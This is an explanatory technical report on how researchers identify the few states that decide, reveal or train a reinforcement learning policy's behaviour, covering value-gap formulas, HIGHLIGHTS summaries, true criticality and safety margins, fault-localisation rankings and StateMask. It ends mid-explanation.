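# Finding the few states that decide what a reinforcement learning policy learns

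## Policies, action values and the claim that a few states matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make behaviour that brought high rewards more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms, and in the past few years it has become a standard way to improve how large language models reason.

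Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In current systems the rule is a neural network, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading its parameters. A single run may contain thousands of choices. Many researchers hold that only a few of those choices matter, and they have built various methods for finding them. But "matter" can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires a few terms.

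### The vocabulary, in a game of Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles face each other across a screen and a ball bounces between them. Farama, an organisation that maintains standard test environments, publishes a version for researchers in which the policy controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The policy can choose from six joystick actions, but these produce only three different moves: up, down or stay.

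The *state* is the full situation at one moment, here the position, speed and direction of the ball and paddles. The *observation* is the information about the state that the policy receives, here a picture of the screen. A single picture shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so a state in which the ball is approaching a paddle and one in which it is moving away can produce the same observation. Such states are called *aliased*. Designers usually avoid this by supplying several successive frames at once, as Wang, Schaul and colleagues did in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015).

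The *reward* in Pong is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the policy's own paddle misses it, and 0 at every other step. Since nearly all steps bring 0, the quantity to maximise is the *return*: the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, an episode being one complete run of the task. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

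With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return instead of 1.

Three more quantities follow from the return. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The *state value* V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, with each action weighted by the probability the policy gives it. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

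A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state. Many training algorithms make an action more likely where its estimated advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative.

Suppose the ball is about to reach the right edge and will pass just above the paddle unless the paddle moves up. The figures in this example are invented, count only the current point and leave out discounting. Moving up returns the ball, after which the policy wins the rally 60% of the time and loses it 40%, so the action value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Staying put or moving down loses the point, so each has an action value of −1. A half-trained policy moves up half the time and makes each of the other two moves a quarter of the time. The state value is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, which gives moving up an advantage of 0.6 and each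 of the other moves an advantage of −0.6.

When the ball is flying towards the opponent, up, down and stay all lead to nearly the same return, so all three advantages are close to zero. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) use Pong to make the same point in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong move can lose the point when the ball is very close, but the policy has time to correct it while the ball is far away. Wang and colleagues had already noticed this pattern in Enduro, a driving game where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. They designed their network around it, with one part that estimates how good the state is and another that estimates how much each action adds.

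*Policy entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. For three moves, the entropy is 1.58 bits when all are equally likely, 1.5 bits for the half-trained policy above, and 0 when the policy always makes the same move. Entropy doesn't directly measure how much the choice of move matters. A policy can have zero entropy and be wrong, or be completely undecided in a state where the choice makes no difference.

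### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit to a model's choices, Zhang (2026) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The policy is the model itself, which already gives every possible next token a probability.

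Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. In the simplest form, the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final result and 0 otherwise, and it gives no reward before the last token. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training an open language model.

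*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that with this reward, the undiscounted return equals the probability of success. The action value of a token is then the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it writes that token next, and the advantage is how far the token moves that chance from its average in the state. Suppose a model halfway through an algebra problem has a 40% chance of finishing correctly. If writing "substitute" next would raise the chance to 55%, that token has an advantage of 0.15. At most positions, the plausible continuations are probably paraphrases of each other, with advantages near zero, like the paddle's moves while the ball is far away.

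The translation is less exact when a model works as an agent, calling tools or browsing websites over many turns. Zhang treats a whole response as one action in this setting, because the environment returns new input between responses and may contain things the model cannot observe. A person looking for the decisive choice then has to find the right turn before finding the right tokens within it.

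### The claim

The best-known version of this idea comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), who wrote in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that for most tasks a few *critical states* capture "the essence of the policy". They call a state critical when it is very important to take a certain action there, which means that a small number of actions have high action values and most have mediocre or low ones. In their example of a car on a highway, it hardly matters whether the car speeds up or slows down a little or drifts slightly to one side when no other vehicles are nearby, but the car has to slow down at once if the vehicle directly in front brakes hard.

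Other groups have had much the same idea. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) looks for the few states where the choice of action greatly changes the chance of success or failure. Researchers measure this in several ways. This report uses *value gap* for any measure of how far apart the action values in a state are, such as the best minus the worst.

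How many states are critical depends on which alternatives one compares the policy's action with. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on an empty, straight road. The state looks harmless, but a driver who suddenly wrenched the wheel round would hit a wall, so on a strict reading the state is critical. If every physically possible action counts, a great many states on a highway are critical too. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their highway example by considering only slight changes of speed and direction. That seems reasonable, but it means that a state is always critical relative to a set of alternatives. The 2018 paper suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps judged by what the policy currently does.

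It also depends on the task. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjectured that only a small subset of a policy's decisions improves on a simple default. They ranked states by importance, let the policy choose its action only in the top-ranked ones, and had it repeat its previous action everywhere else. In Pong, the policy kept 90% of its performance while choosing in 21% of the states, which made up 42% of the steps. In Space Invaders, 30% of the states were enough, but they made up 93% of the steps. The states that mattered were thus a minority in both games, but they accounted for less than half of the steps only in Pong.

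### Three claims in one

Huang and colleagues define critical states by their effect on the outcome and then use them to show people what a policy has learned. This joins two claims that can be true or false separately: that a few states *decide the outcome*, and that a few states *reveal what the policy has learned*. A third claim, often made alongside them, is that a few states *supply what the policy learns*.

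The claim about outcomes concerns what would happen if the policy acted differently. The Pong results bear on it, as does a recent experiment with language models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 120 competition mathematics problems to compare a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The base model solved 10.00% at the first attempt and the trained model 19.32%. When the base model generated the text but used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, it solved 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. So a small share of the token choices accounted for most of the improvement. But each substituted token also changed the text from which the base model continued, and as a result its average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

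Whether a few states supply most of what the policy learns depends on where the training signal comes from. An outcome can depend on a state that provides no useful signal. States that do provide one are called *trainable states* here, meaning that the reward depends on the current action and the policy can still improve. Common training methods do little to distinguish these states, and Zhang notes that several give every token in a response the same credit. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Google's Gemma model on tasks in which a tool the model needs is missing when the user makes the request and becomes available one turn later. Training only the response after the tool appeared raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, averaged over four runs. Training only the response before it appeared, where the model has to hold back, lowered accuracy to 9.5%, though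 that figure is a point estimate without a spread.

A state is informative about what a policy has learned if seeing the policy act there helps a person predict what it will do elsewhere, or tell it apart from another policy. Deciding states need not do this. Pouget and colleagues compared a high-performing and a low-performing policy for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. In the top 10% of states by their ranking, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time, and most of the differences between them were in lower-ranked states. Pouget and colleagues suggest that policies learn the right actions in the most important states first, so even a poor policy handles those states. They call this initial work, and it covers one simple task, but it shows that a list of high-stakes states can miss what separates a good policy from a bad one. Some of the most informative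 states may be *ambiguous states*, where two goals that both fit the policy's experience call for different actions and training never settled which action is right.

The Pong state from earlier shows that a state can still decide the point after the policy has nothing left to learn there. The ball is about to pass above the paddle, and after long training the policy moves up every time. Moving up is still worth 0.2 and any other action −1, a value gap of 1.2. But because the policy always moves up, the state value is now 0.2 as well, and the advantage of moving up is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage of the chosen action is zero for any policy that always takes the action with the highest value. An observer can still see from this state that the policy can return such a ball, but the training algorithm has nothing left to reinforce. If the policy still errs once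 in a hundred visits, the advantage of moving up is 0.012, a fiftieth of what it was for the half-trained policy.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar in an early trial. In one group of sampled runs, the model correctly held back every time while the tool was missing. The reward still varied between 0 and 1 across those runs, even though the model had handled that turn equally well in all of them.

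### Why a person checking a policy would want such states

Nobody can examine everything a policy does or might do. Grushin and colleagues describe an analyst who wants to know why a program lost a game of Pong, or why it sent a shipment on detours that delayed it by 20 hours. Such a run can last thousands or even millions of steps. For language models, Zhang reports 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens for a single answer to a hard competition problem, and 100,000 to more than 500,000 for a typical agent run; in one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A person could read one such transcript carefully, but training produces far more than anyone could read.

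The usual substitute is a summary statistic, but Huang and colleagues point out that a passenger who hears that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without an accident still doesn't know which situations the car can't handle. The passenger might learn more from ten well-chosen situations. In one of their examples, the passenger learns that the car's policy treats stopping as critical at red lights, for pedestrians on a crosswalk, and at empty crosswalks. One person decides not to ride because of the empty crosswalks. Another is willing to ride but plans to take the wheel if a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, because the list doesn't include that situation.

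The analyst and the passenger need different lists. The analyst wants the decisions that made a run fail, all of which are in the record of that run. The passenger wants to know where the car will do something they do not expect, and the situations that would show this may not have come up in any run so far.

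## Value gaps: how much the choice of action changes the expected outcome

Making a short list of important states requires a score to rank them by. Most methods use a value gap, but there are several ways to turn a state's action values into one number, and they often rank different states highest.

### Five formulas

The simplest formula subtracts the worst action value from the best:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

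Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used I(s) to decide when a trained program should advise one that was still learning. The teacher could suggest an action only a limited number of times, 1,000 in their Pac-Man experiments, or about half the steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, saving the advice for states with a high I(s) helped slightly but consistently more than giving it all at the start. Correcting only the student's mistakes helped even more, since advice doesn't help a student who was already going to choose the right action. The formula comes from J. A. Clouse's 1996 doctoral thesis, which used it to estimate how confident a learner was.

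Huang and colleagues replaced the worst action value with the average:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of actions. The result is the expected loss from taking one action at random instead of the best one, and a state counts as critical if this loss exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues also considered policy entropy, counting a state as critical when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that does this in every state, so they trained theirs with a bonus for acting randomly, which teaches it to concentrate its probability only where the choice of action matters. Action values were still more reliable. A policy can sometimes get the bonus through a quirk of the environment. For example, if the environment clips actions to a permitted range, the policy can spread its probability over many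 out-of-range actions that all have the same effect.

A random action isn't always the sensible comparison. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, compare the best action with what a default policy π̄ would do:

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − Σₐ π̄(a|s) Q(s, a)

Jacq and colleagues call this the *lazy gap*. The policy being trained can leave each choice to the default policy or take control and incur a fixed penalty η, and its action values include these penalties. They prove that the best policy takes control only where the lazy gap is larger than η. The threshold therefore has a meaning that it lacks in the other methods, because it equals the penalty for making a decision. If η is larger than the largest lazy gap under the default policy's own action values, taking control is never worthwhile. With a random default, the formula has the same form as the one Huang and colleagues used.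 On Atari games, policies trained this way reached competitive scores while taking control in a limited subset of states.

The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Jacq and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Marc Bellemare and colleagues for it.

The last formula uses the variance. Before the policy acts, the return is uncertain for two reasons: nobody knows which action will come next, and nobody knows how things will turn out after it. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* defines the importance of a state as the part of the uncertainty that disappears, on average, once the action is known:

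SI(s) = Var(R | s) − Eₐ[Var(R | s, a)] = Varₐ[Q(s, a)]

The second step is a standard identity in probability theory, so there is no need to estimate the full distribution of returns. The paper treats all actions as equally likely and always calls the top 10% of states critical, even in a task where no choice matters much.

### Two states that the formulas rank in opposite orders

Suppose two states each offer five actions. In state A, the action values are (1, 1, 1, 1, −1), so four actions are equally good and one is much worse. In state B, they are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so one action is good and the rest are mediocre.

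| Measure | State A | State B | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 2 | 1 | The most that one wrong action can cost |
| Variance | 0.64 | 0.16 | How much of the uncertainty about the return comes from the choice of action |
| Best minus average | 0.4 | 0.8 | The expected cost of one random action |
| Best minus second best | 0 | 1 | The least that any departure from the best action can cost |

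State A resembles the empty, straight road from earlier, where almost any action is fine except turning the wheel sharply. State B is more like the moment when the car in front brakes hard and only one response will work. A should rank first if the aim is to find where a malfunction could do the most damage, and B should rank first if the aim is to find where the policy needs to have learned something specific. The second aim is closer to what Huang and colleagues mean by a critical state. Variance ranks A first here, as best minus worst does, because it squares the differences, so a single disaster outweighs several moderate losses.

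The lazy gap can rank either state first, depending on the default policy. If the default is random, the gap equals the best action's value minus the average, and B comes first. If the default instead takes the first action 90% of the time and the last action 10%, then, ignoring penalties for taking control later, the lazy gap is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in A and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 in B, so A comes first.

Real tasks produce the same disagreements. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* tests its formula in a maze of 11 by 11 cells, where cliffs fill the middle column except for one gap in the centre. Reaching the goal on the far side brings +1 and stepping onto a cliff brings −1. If we ignore discounting, the four moves in the gap are worth (1, 1, −1, −1), because the policy can still reach the goal after moving forward or back, but both sideways moves land on a cliff.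 In an ordinary cell beside a cliff, only one move is fatal, so the values are (1, 1, 1, −1). Best minus worst is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the gap from the other cells beside a cliff. The variance is 1 in the gap and 0.75 beside a cliff, which fits the paper's finding that the gap scored highest in the maze. Best minus second best is zero in the gap, because stepping back only delays reaching the goal, and the delay has no effect without discounting.

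These measures also depend on which actions are available. Pong has six joystick actions for only three distinct moves. When two actions produce the best move, best minus second best is zero, however much depends on that move. Adding harmless actions to state A would shrink best minus average, even though the disaster would be just as bad. Best minus worst tends to grow as actions are added, because it becomes more likely that one of them is terrible. A language model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens probably has a ruinous option at nearly every position.

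### From scores to a summary: HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used best minus worst to make short video summaries of a policy's behaviour. They wanted to spare people from watching hours of uneventful footage, such as a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Their program runs the policy in simulation and does the following:

1. At every step, it computes I(s) and keeps the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
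2. If the summary holds fewer than five clips, or if I(s) is higher than the lowest score in the summary, it opens a new clip for this state. If the summary is already full, it drops the clip with the lowest score.
3. Ten steps later, it saves the contents of its memory as the clip, which therefore shows the important state, the 29 steps before it and the ten after it.
4. It adds no further clip until 50 steps have passed since the important state, so that clips don't overlap.
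5. It continues until it has run 50 simulated games.

These numbers are the settings Amir and Amir used in their experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, where important states include close encounters with ghosts and chances to eat a power pellet. The program makes its decisions as the game runs. This saves time and memory, but it also means that once the program has chosen a state for a clip, it skips a more important state 20 steps later, and the clip ends before reaching it.

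The five highest scores may also come from five nearly identical scenes. Amir and Amir therefore built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state only if the new one scores higher. A less important scene can then stay in the summary as long as no similar scene scores higher. The method needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features. People who watched either kind of summary were better at picking the stronger of two policies than people who watched random clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), which tested summaries written by a language model, still used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as the benchmark.

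### Valuable states, bottlenecks and strategic states

A state's value does not show whether the state is critical. The value is high when the policy is certain to win and low when it is certain to lose, but the value gap is zero in both cases. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* gives an example from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is critical while the ball is falling and the paddle is out of place. Once the paddle is sure to hit the ball whatever the policy does next, the state is no longer critical, even though the policy is doing well.

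In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between the best and worst action values leaves out how firmly a policy is heading for its goal, so they multiply the gap by a second term. They tried several terms, including one based on policy entropy, and preferred a measure of closeness to the goal: the value of the current state divided by the value of the goal state. They average the product over a whole run and use the result to rank runs.

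Clifford and colleagues tested this on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by best minus worst alone had an average reward of 117 and lasted 1,000 steps, the time limit. With the goal term, the top five averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a given height, adding the goal term reduced the average length only from 70.0 to 68.8 steps. They also took the top run from each ranking, forced a different action at each state in turn and let the policy continue from there. Every change worsened the run chosen with the goal term, while some improved the run chosen without it.

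This is good evidence that the new score finds successful runs, but successful runs pass through high-value states almost by definition. None of the six scores in the comparison used state value without the value gap, so it's unclear what the gap contributes. A close variant, which scales the state value by its known range instead of by the goal's value, did no better than best minus worst in LunarLander (an average reward of 121, again at the time limit). The preferred ratio is also an odd measure of closeness to the goal in Acrobot, where every step gives a reward of −1, so state values are negative and largest in size far from the goal. The method ranks whole runs, so the experiments don't show that it picks out critical states any better. Clifford and colleagues leave finding the few critical states within a run to future work.

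*Bottlenecks* are also easy to confuse with critical states. A bottleneck is a state that most routes have to cross, such as the only door between two rooms. Researchers usually find bottlenecks by counting visits or by dividing a map of the states into clusters, without comparing the outcomes of different actions. The gap in the cliff maze is both a bottleneck and a critical state. If walls replaced the cliffs, every route would still have to cross the gap, but a wrong move there would add at most two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, two extra steps reduce the value of reaching the goal by about 2%.

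*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) describes SSX, a method for finding *strategic states*, the intermediate goals that a policy seems to be heading for. SSX computes the most likely path between every pair of states under the policy and groups states that are well connected by these paths into clusters. For each cluster, it then selects states that lie on many of the paths leading out, giving priority to states that are far apart. In a grid of four connected rooms, the clusters were roughly the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. In large environments, SSX considers only states within a set number of moves of the current one.

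Unlike most bottlenecks, strategic states depend on the policy, so a door that the policy never uses wouldn't count. But SSX doesn't use action values. A person can learn from SSX that the policy will head for the door on the right, and from a value gap whether missing that door would matter. SSX may well be more useful for predicting behaviour.

### Small mistakes with continuous actions

A robot arm's action is a set of numbers, such as how far to move along each axis, so there are infinitely many possible actions. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the range into steps. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* instead draws 1,000 random actions to estimate the variance of expected return for a simulated walking robot. With either method, most of the actions compared are wild movements that a competent policy would never make.

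Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, consider only small errors. They work with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations instead of learning from rewards, but they use reinforcement learning to measure how critical each state is. They freeze the policy and train a second network, the adversary, to add a small disturbance to each of its actions so that the task fails. The adversary receives −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it does not. Along with the adversary they train a critic, a network that estimates the adversary's return, Q̄. A higher Q̄ therefore means that failure is more likely. The score, called SCRIM, is the worst increase that a permitted disturbance δ can cause:

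C(s) = max over δ of Q̄(s, a* + δ) − Q̄(s, a*)

Here a* is the action in the demonstration, and each component of δ has a fixed limit. With actions scaled from −1 to 1, the limit was 0.2 for one simulated task and 0.005 for three others. In practice, Ciftci and colleagues use the adversary's disturbance instead of searching for the maximum.

The simulated task with the larger limit was to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. SCRIM peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A small error at that point makes the hammer fall later. The variance and best-minus-average measures missed this phase and peaked during contact with objects.

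To test whether the scores were useful, Ciftci and colleagues retrained the policies with high-scoring states appearing more often in the training data. They did the same with other measures, adjusted so that each concentrated the data to the same degree. The success rates over 100 attempts were:

| Weighting of states | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
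| All equal | 68% | 39% | 26% | 61% | 48.5% |
| Best minus average | 74% | 33% | 10% | 67% | 46.0% |
| Variance | 77% | 44.6% | 10% | 65% | 49.2% |
| SCRIM | 91% | 47% | 25% | 83% | 61.5% |

Training on only a quarter of the states, chosen with the help of SCRIM, gave an average of 54%, better than training on all of them equally. On a real robot arm, weighting by SCRIM raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the improvement at stacking cubes is a rise from 14 successes to 19 and could be partly luck.

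The ordinary value gaps did little better than equal weighting on average, and much worse at inserting a peg, which suggests that they are poor guides to where precision matters. The test is indirect, though, because a weighting can only help if the policy still makes mistakes in the states given more weight. Ciftci and colleagues think SCRIM didn't help with the peg because the original policy was already fairly accurate in the critical states. Computing SCRIM also requires making the robot fail on purpose. The two real tasks took 50 and 150 practice runs, which is practical with cubes and tape but would not be with a car.

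### What the formulas take for granted

All these measures treat the action values as known, but in practice a network has learned them and they can be wrong. Torrey and Taylor computed I(s) from the teacher's action values because the student's were still unreliable, and Amir and Amir warn that a weak policy's values may not pick out the states that people would consider important. If a car never learned in training that a pedestrian might step out at a certain spot, the estimated gap there will be small. That error is informative for a passenger who wants to know what the car has learned, which is how Huang and colleagues use it, but it will mislead an analyst who wants to know where the danger is.

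Estimation errors can also make gaps appear where none exist. Suppose five actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will then be about 0.23 on average. With 18 actions, as in the full Atari joystick set, it will be about 0.36. A ranking of states by gap can therefore fill up with states whose estimates are merely noisy.

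The estimates are likely to be worst for actions the policy rarely takes, because training provides little data about them. Best minus worst depends on such an action whenever the policy has learned to avoid the worst one. Amir and Amir raise a related objection that, with many actions available, the worst one may be something the policy would never take. Weighting the actions by the policy's own probabilities would avoid this, but if the policy always takes the best action, the weighted average equals the best value and the gap is zero everywhere. The alternatives have to come from somewhere else, such as the default policy of Jacq and colleagues or the small disturbances of Ciftci and colleagues, who point out that their critic only has to be accurate near the actions the policy takes.

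Some methods don't require action values. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes labelling a state as critical when the policy network's highest and lowest action scores are far enough apart. If the network outputs action values, this difference is the best action's value minus the worst's. If it outputs probabilities, the difference shows only how decided the policy is, as policy entropy does.

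The formulas also account for only one wrong action, after which the policy carries on as usual. A competent policy will often recover, so the gap will be small. SCRIM is an exception because its critic accounts for further interference by the adversary. The drawback is that an extra disturbance now adds little to the score if the adversary can ruin the task later anyway.

In Pong, many steps pass before the ball comes close, and the policy can correct a single wrong move at any of them, so each of these states has a value gap close to zero. But if the policy moves the paddle the wrong way at every one of these steps, it loses the point.

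## Replacing actions and replaying: measuring a state's importance by intervention

A value gap is only as accurate as the network that estimates it. In a simulator, the effect of a wrong action can be measured more directly by replacing the policy's action, letting the game continue and seeing how the score changes. Because the score comes from the game itself, it can serve as ground truth for checking the estimates. Replacing actions for several steps in a row can also reveal harm that builds up over a series of wrong moves.

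### True criticality

Grushin and colleagues define the *true criticality* of a moment as the return the policy loses, on average, if random actions replace its own for n steps:

c(t, n) = E[R | policy acts throughout] − E[R | random actions from step t to step t + n − 1]

Here R is the discounted return from step t onwards. After the n random actions, the agent follows the policy again. Each random action comes from the full list of available actions, so it sometimes matches the policy's choice.

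With n = 1, this is the state value minus the plain average of the action values. In the earlier Pong example, moving up was worth 0.2 and each of the other two moves −1, so a policy that always moves up has a true criticality of 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8 in that state. Best minus average gives the same number if the estimated action values are correct. True criticality doesn't need that condition, because it comes from playing the game out:

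1. Run the policy up to step t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the policy continue for h more steps and record the discounted return.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy play the rest of the h steps and record the return again.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random actions until the average is precise enough, then subtract that average from the return in step 2.

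With a discount factor of 0.99, Grushin and colleagues set h to 459 steps, because later rewards would make up only about 1% of the difference if the effect were spread evenly over time. They run at least ten trials and stop once the average is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of its true value. In Pong, where a point is worth 1, that is precise enough to find the moments when a point is at stake, but not to rank the less important ones.

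Step 2 needs only one run if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same result. Otherwise it requires averaging several runs. If the simulator cannot save its state, one can replay a deterministic game from the start. The method does not work in environments that are neither deterministic nor reloadable, which include most of the world outside simulators.

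In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper on the same work, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain why they chose random actions over the worst one. The worst action would have to come from the policy's own ranking, and a policy with a blind spot may rank a harmless action last. They also considered the variance of the return, but variance can rise even when random actions do less harm. Suppose the policy's action brings 100 and each of 20 other actions brings −100. One random action then lowers the return by about 190 on average, and the variance is 1,814. If the 21 actions instead bring −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action lowers the return by only 100 on average, but the variance is 3,667.

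True criticality depends on the policy as well as on the state. In the Pong example, a badly trained policy that always kept the paddle still would get −1, while a random move would get −0.6 on average, so the true criticality would be −0.4 even though the choice of move still decides the point. Measuring against the best possible policy would avoid this, but it would require finding that policy first.

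### From a slow measurement to a safety margin

This simulation takes too long to run while a policy is operating, so Grushin and colleagues use a quick proxy and calibrate it against true criticality. The proxy is the highest action value minus the lowest or, for a network that outputs probabilities, the highest log probability minus the lowest.

For each policy, they ran 1,000 games and picked one moment from each. They chose half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of the proxy, since high values are rare. At each moment they recorded the proxy and measured true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. After smoothing the data, they read off an upper bound for each proxy value and number of random actions, with about 95% of the true criticalities below it.

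The *safety margin* is the largest n for which this bound, and the bound for every smaller n, stays within the loss the user will accept. Suppose the user accepts a loss of up to 1, and the bounds at the current proxy value are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions. The safety margin is then 4. While the policy runs, the system only has to compute the proxy and look up the margin in a table. A poor proxy makes the margins smaller than they need to be, because the bounds have to allow for critical moments where the proxy value is too low.

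To test the bounds, Grushin and colleagues calculated them from 800 of the moments, leaving out the 5% with the highest proxy values, and checked them on the other 200. True criticality stayed within the bound in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the policy and n. The Pong results showed why calibration is necessary. For one policy, which won nearly every point, the proxy underestimated the importance of a range of situations. Another policy sometimes lost a second point after the random actions ended, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

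The two policies tested on Beamrider, a shooting game, had reached only an intermediate level, so there were more failures to study. One was trained with an algorithm called A3C and the other with APE-X. With an accepted loss of 1, the A3C policy's safety margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole games but only 2.5 at the step just before the policy lost its ship. For the APE-X policy, the corresponding averages were 4.7 and 2.0.

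For the A3C policy, 47% of losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins. For the APE-X policy the figure was 22%, still well above the 5% expected by chance. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. But nobody intervened during the experiment, and the 47% figure describes the step just before the ship's destruction, when it may be too late to save it.

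The 47% figure also uses only the proxy, since Grushin and colleagues counted how often the proxy was in its top 5% just before a loss. They point out that true criticality should be low at such moments, because the policy's own actions destroy the ship. The proxy stays high because the policy has usually met similar situations in which its choice mattered and was right. So the result is good evidence that a value gap can warn of failures, but not that true criticality can.

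### Scoring many states from one set of runs

Measuring true criticality requires a new set of simulations for every state. Pouget and colleagues, whose rankings for Pong and Space Invaders were discussed earlier, score all states from a single set of runs. They use *fault localisation*, a software testing technique that compares the lines of code run in failed tests with those run in successful ones to look for a bug.

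When a run reaches a new state, Pouget and colleagues' program picks at random between the policy's action and a default action, and it keeps that choice if the state comes up again in that run. A run passes if it meets a condition such as a minimum score. For each state, the program counts the passes and failures with the policy's action and with the default. Suppose 45 of 60 runs passed when the policy acted in one state, but only 10 of 40 passed with the default. The pass rate drops from 75% to 25%, so the state ranks high. The researchers turn the counts into scores with four standard formulas and report the best result of the four at each point.

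Exactly the same screen rarely appears twice in an Atari game, so the program has to treat similar screens as one state. Pouget and colleagues shrink each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels. In six of 23 Atari games, the policy still never regained 90% of its original score, even when it acted in every state on the list, because new playthroughs kept producing unlisted states.

In the other games, the ranking needed far fewer states than a random order did, but this advantage often vanished when Pouget and colleagues counted steps instead of states. In Demon Attack, 20% of the states were enough, but they made up 98% of the steps, compared with 99% for the random order. In Phoenix, the ranking needed more steps than the random order (97% against 92%). It needed far fewer in CartPole (22% against 69%) and Breakout (54% against 99%).

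*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) used a direct estimate of how much the return falls when a random action replaces the policy's action, instead of the counts. In 20 small grid worlds with lava to avoid, this ranking did about as well as the count-based one.

### StateMask: learning where random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, turned the question round. They trained a second network, the mask, to find the steps where random actions do *not* change the outcome, and treated the remaining steps as important. The method works as follows:

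1. Freeze the policy and treat it as part of the environment.
2. At each step, show the mask the current state. It outputs a probability of replacing the policy's action with a different, random one.
3. Train the mask by reinforcement learning to replace actions without changing the policy's average return.
4. Take the probability that the mask leaves the policy's action alone as the importance of the state.

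If η stands for the expected return, the objective is:

minimise |η(masked policy) − η(original policy)|, with an average share of replaced actions of at least c

The condition on c is the sparsity constraint. Without it, the mask could reach a difference of zero by never replacing any actions. In practice, Cheng and colleagues turn the constraint into a bonus for replacing actions, with a weight w. In five of their ten games they set w to zero, so nothing in the objective stops the mask from leaving every action alone. They varied w in two games, Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, and found that it had little effect on the quality of the ranking.

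The objective is to keep the return equal because a mask that maximised it would hide a weak policy's mistakes by putting random actions where the policy goes wrong. Cheng and colleagues tried maximising the return with a half-trained policy for Breakthrough, a board game. The return-maximising mask changed the policy's return by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask.

An equal return is harder to train for. If the algorithm simply raised the return whenever it was too low and lowered it whenever it was too high, it could swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues therefore require the new return to lie between the old one and its mirror image on the other side of the target:

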